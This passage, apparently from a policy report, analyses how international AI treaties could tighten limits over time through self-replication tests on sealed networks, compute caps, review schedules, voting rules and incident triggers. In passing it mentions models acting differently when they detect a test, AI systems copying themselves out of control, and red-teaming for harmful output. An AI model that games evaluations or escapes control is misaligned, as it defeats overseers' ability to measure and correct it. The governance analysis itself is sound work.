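Officials would need a test to enforce this ban. Suppose an annex to the treaty requires each new model to attempt the task repeatedly on a sealed network, and prohibits any model that might succeed more than 3 per cent of the time. If a model fails 100 times in a row, officials can be about 95 per cent confident that its success rate is below 3 per cent. The parties could tighten the ban by lowering the permitted rate to 1 per cent, which would require a model to fail about 300 times in a row, or by giving the model better tools during the test. Making the task harder would loosen the ban, because fewer models would succeed.

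Test results depend heavily on who does the testing and for how long. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) describes an experiment in which testers tried to make an AI system produce harmful output. Nobody succeeded on all ten test cases in 3,000 hours of testing, but several people did within five days once the public could try. A model might also behave differently when it detects a test, much as Volkswagen's diesels did in emissions tests.

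Some proposals avoid these problems by limiting the computing power used to train a model. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025) contains a complete draft treaty. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what models can do, but nobody can confidently predict that before training. Their draft therefore prohibits training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations, slightly below what some leading models of 2025 had used, and requires inspectors to approve runs above 10²².

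### How quickly an unchanged limit becomes lax

A fixed cap on computing power loosens in effect as training becomes more efficient, as does the EU's computing threshold. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third each year. At that rate, after four years a cap of 10²⁴ operations would allow models that would have needed 81 (3⁴) times as much computing power at the start. To keep out the same models, the cap would have to fall to about 1.2 × 10²².

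By then, a training run just under 10²² operations, which needs no approval under the draft, would produce a model about as capable as one trained with 8 × 10²³ operations at the start, which is four-fifths of the prohibited level. Such a run takes about a week on 16 advanced chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025.

Infrequent reviews cause similar trouble for a ban on behaviour. Researchers track the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete, measured by the time a skilled person would need. If that length doubles every four months, it doubles twelve times in a four-year review period, growing by a factor of 4,096. Systems that could handle a one-hour task at one review could handle a task requiring about two years of full-time work at the next.

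| Time between reviews | Doublings of task length | Growth in what a fixed computing cap admits |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 0.5 | 1.2 times |
| 1 year | 3 | 3 times |
| 3 years | 9 | 27 times |
| 4 years | 12 | 81 times |

Both rates are contested. If task length doubled every seven months, it would grow roughly 116-fold in four years. If efficiency doubled each year instead of tripling, the fixed cap would allow 16 times as much over four years, and if it quadrupled, 256 times as much. Progress is also uneven. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the computing power needed by a factor of seven. The draft treaty would ban most research into more efficient training, which would slow efficiency gains if governments could enforce it.

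The Montreal Protocol requires a review at least every four years, which looks far too slow for AI at any of these rates. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) describes faster proposals. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil want governments to review a computing threshold at least once a year, while Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler suggest revising thresholds as often as every couple of months.

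A review may change nothing, as with the American water rules, so the parties could instead agree at the outset that the cap will fall to a third of its previous level each year unless they decide otherwise. After four years, the cap would be five times stricter than they intended if efficiency had only doubled each year, and about three times too loose if it had quadrupled. Leaving the cap unchanged would produce a larger error in either case. The replication test has no comparable formula, so somebody would have to revise it by hand, perhaps twice a year.

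### Who sets the stricter level

The parties to the Montreal Protocol relied on expert panels when they tightened their limits, and a similar body for AI could recommend changes to the replication test. The UN's new AI panel could not do this under its present mandate. An AI body would also need more access than the ozone panels had, because any well-equipped laboratory can measure CFC-11 in the air, but outsiders cannot examine an unreleased model without its developer's permission. The draft treaty would let a technical body require tests of models trained within the limits and use the results to propose new thresholds.

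Such tests provide better evidence of safety than of danger. Scholefield and colleagues cite Luca Righetti's argument that a model without a dangerous capability in testing is probably safe in that respect, but one that has it is not necessarily dangerous. For example, a model that copies itself across a sealed network might still fail against a real company's defences. Governments would have to decide how to treat such models.

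Majority voting lets the parties act on the experts' advice without new ratifications, and the contrast between the Stockholm and Rotterdam conventions suggests that the voting rule matters. The parties could keep the ban on self-replication in the main text and put the test for it in an annex that two-thirds of them could change. They might also require the support of a majority of the countries where leading developers are based. With 90 parties, six of them home to such developers, a change would need at least 60 votes, including at least four from those six.

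Even if neither the United States nor China could block a stricter test alone, either could leave the agreement, and the test would achieve little without the country whose companies it targeted. The draft treaty gives each country a veto over every lasting change. That may be realistic, but the limits can then tighten only as fast as the more reluctant country allows.

Tacit acceptance ended the ratification delays in shipping and could help an AI treaty, because many governments have few AI specialists and might take years to respond to a technical proposal. But the shipping procedure normally takes two and a half years after a change is adopted. In that period, the length of tasks AI can complete would double seven or eight times if it doubled every four months. An objection period of 60 days would suit a replication test better.

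The head of the draft treaty's technical body could tighten a threshold immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the United States and China both approved it. Negotiators who wanted the limits to tighten could reverse this default, so that the stricter threshold stayed in place unless both governments voted to lift it.

### When the parties cannot agree

If a treaty bans everything it does not list as allowed, as the London Protocol does for dumping at sea, the ban stays in place when the parties deadlock. The draft treaty takes this approach to training runs above 10²² operations, which may use only techniques on an approved list. A replication treaty could forbid AI systems to start copies of themselves except in listed situations, such as a supervised safety test or a rise in demand within the developer's own data centre. A new kind of AI agent that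 launched other agents would then stay illegal until the parties agreed to list it.

However, software constantly copies itself for harmless reasons, so a short list would disrupt ordinary work and create pressure for broad exceptions. Large training runs are easier to control this way because they are few and expensive.

Anti-backsliding clauses, such as the one for American appliance standards, have stopped officials from loosening limits but have not stopped legislators. In an AI agreement, such a clause could stop the parties from raising the permitted success rate from 1 per cent back to 3. It should not prevent changes to the test itself, because scientists may find the test faulty, and a better one may permit some models that the old one would have prohibited. The parties could allow for this by requiring two-thirds of the votes to tighten the annex and three-quarters to loosen it.

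The draft treaty instead requires the United States and China to agree on any amendment, whether it loosens or tightens the limits. Scher and colleagues argue that this protects the agreement from short-term pressure to weaken it. The requirement also makes a weak provision equally hard to strengthen.

### Building up commitments

In the Cologne experiment, people contributed almost twice as much when they could do so in small steps and see what others gave. Governments could build up verification in the same way. Each might declare its largest data centres in one month, share the results of replication tests in the next, and then admit foreign inspectors to a single site, stopping at any point if the others stopped. The draft treaty comes with a similar plan to start with transparency and build up to the full restrictions. The prohibition itself is harder to introduce in steps, because a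 single system that escaped might be impossible to recall.

Binding collective minimums roughly doubled cooperation compared with a ratchet rule alone, but only among players with identical interests. A treaty could let each government propose how many trials a model must undergo, then bind every party to the lowest proposal. If the United States proposed 300, China 200 and a country without a major developer 20, the minimum would be 20. Letting only countries with major developers propose would raise it to 200. The least willing of those countries would still set the level, so the minimum would rise further only if the parties repeated the process and that country raised its proposal.

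Trade restrictions and a fund helped the Montreal Protocol attract nearly every country. Similarly, the draft treaty would let only members own large groups of AI chips, under supervision. Scholefield and colleagues regard trade and the sharing of AI's benefits as the most promising incentives. For example, countries that accepted a stricter replication test could receive cheap access to models that had passed it.

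These rewards would appeal most to countries that import chips and models, and least to the United States and China, whose participation matters most. The rewards could also spread the equipment that makes violations possible. A treaty that offers chips therefore needs inspectors who can check them, and the inspectors' workload grows as more countries join.

### Deciding in advance how to respond to an incident

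A disaster is more likely to change the rules if a proposal is ready, so a treaty could specify the response beforehand. For example, if an AI system copied itself outside its developer's control, the treaty could require all parties to suspend training of comparable systems for 90 days. A stricter test, already drafted, would then take effect unless the parties voted against it.

A suspension is of little use if nobody can check it. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) want governments to build an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional capacity to halt dangerous AI development on demand. They argue that even people who see no need for a halt now should want this capacity.

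The trigger should also respond to near misses, such as a model completing nine of the ten steps needed to replicate, because the first escape might be irreversible. But a company has a reason not to report a near miss if it expects the report to stop its training. To counter this, the draft treaty would protect whistleblowers and offer them asylum. Conversely, Finke points out that someone who wanted to keep restrictions in place could stage an incident.

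### What the existing proposals would do

The conditional treaty that Scholefield and colleagues proposed in March 2025 would require developers to undergo audits above a computing threshold that government AI safety institutes would set and revise. It has no absolute cap, but if the institutes found that a model posed an unacceptable risk, governments would have to ensure that its development paused. The limit could tighten without a treaty change as the institutes improved their tests, much like a state-of-the-art clause. The proposal does not explain what happens if American and Chinese institutes disagree about the same model.

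Other researchers prefer a framework convention, which begins with general duties and adds detailed protocols later. In *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (2024), Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues suggest an early protocol that sorts AI by risk. Low-risk systems would need no international rules, riskier ones would need licences, and only a joint international laboratory could develop the very risky ones. Systems that posed an extreme risk to humanity would be illegal until adequate safety measures existed. A core group of countries could adopt the protocol first, though it should eventually apply to all countries.

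Self-replicating AI would probably belong in the highest category, and the parties could tighten the rules by moving other systems up. But the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons has the same structure and still has no protocol on autonomous weapons. *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach* (Villalobos and Maas, 2024) examines framework conventions as a model for AI and, according to Scholefield and colleagues, recommends listing the likely protocols at the start, with timetables for negotiating them. A timetable makes delay more visible but cannot force anyone to agree.

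| Proposal | Main limit | Who could tighten it | If governments disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | No training above 10²⁴ operations | Technical body for 30 days, then the United States and China together | The earlier threshold returns |
| Scholefield and colleagues | Audits above a computing threshold, with pauses for unacceptable risk | AI safety institutes | Not settled |
| Cass-Beggs and colleagues | Rules that depend on the level of risk | Parties, through protocols | Probably no new protocol, or one among willing states |
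| Finke | Computing cap for five years | Not the focus of the proposal | The agreement ends unless they extend it |

### When a limit should be relaxed

In July 2026, Finke asked how an agreement to limit AI should end. None of the earlier weapons and environmental treaties he examined specified conditions under which the whole treaty would lapse because it had achieved its purpose. He recommends a five-year cap on computing, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for raising the cap. These would cover AI systems that escape control, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If governments could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end.

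This arrangement may attract governments that fear a permanent restriction, but it favours those that want the limit to disappear, because they need only refuse to agree. Finke acknowledges that developers could also spend the last year preparing for a burst of training. And if efficiency tripled each year, an unchanged cap would allow 243 times as much by the end of the five years, so most of the relaxation might happen before anyone had agreed to it. The agreement therefore needs a rule for lowering the cap as well as one for raising it.

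Scher and colleagues chose the opposite default, a treaty that would last indefinitely, possibly for decades, until researchers had a long record of solving the problem of controlling advanced AI. A country could leave after a year's notice but would have to give up or disable its large groups of AI chips. If it then tried to build superintelligence, other members could respond with sabotage or even military force. Finke recommends only four months' notice, because that is the shortest time in which anyone has built a leading AI data centre. With longer notice, an outsider might catch up before members were free to respond.

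### Objections to limits that can tighten

A government may refuse to join if others can later impose obligations that it would not have accepted at the start. This worry is serious for AI because nobody knows how valuable the forbidden activity will become. The Council of Europe's AI convention of 2024, the first binding international treaty on AI, illustrates what negotiators may give up to attract members. GPPi's *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (2026) concludes that the convention's treatment of national security will probably weaken it, although compromises also made it more accessible and easier to adapt to new technology. China has not joined despite these compromises.

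The Montreal Protocol's binding adjustments did not deter countries from joining, but giving up CFCs threatened no country's military position. An AI treaty could reduce the fear of later tightening by limiting how far the annex can change without new ratification. For example, it could let the parties lower the computing cap each year, but to no less than a third of its level. A country that joined when the cap was 10²⁴ operations would then know that the cap could not fall below about 3.3 × 10²³ in the first year without its consent. Cuts of that size would keep pace with the estimated gains in efficiency, and larger cuts would need each country's consent.

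Governments may also distrust the experts. Many of the people who understand advanced AI are current or former employees of the companies that build it. Even an honest council might weigh dangers differently from the governments it advises, for instance by worrying more about rogue AI than about unemployment. Finke thinks countries would see a council with power over the whole question as a threat to their sovereignty.

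Governments might accept a council that answered narrow questions. American and Chinese teams could separately check whether a model copied itself in 300 trials, but they could not check the probability of human extinction over 25 years in this way. Governments would still vote on how to respond, which would protect them from a biased council but also let them ignore a good one.

An absolute ban on a dangerous capability might never need tightening. Finke suggests that restrictions on capabilities such as self-replication might not need conditions for relaxing them, because they describe the danger directly instead of using computing power as a proxy for it. The same reasoning could apply to tightening them. The ban on biological weapons, for example, already covers germs that nobody has yet created.

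Yet that treaty still lacks routine inspections, so the procedure for improving a ban can matter even when its wording is complete. A ban on self-replication would need new tests as models acquired new ways to copy themselves. Even a rule without a numerical limit, such as one that no AI system may authorise a nuclear launch, could weaken if officers came to approve whatever an AI warning system recommended. The parties might then want to extend the ban to the warning system, and would need a procedure for doing so.
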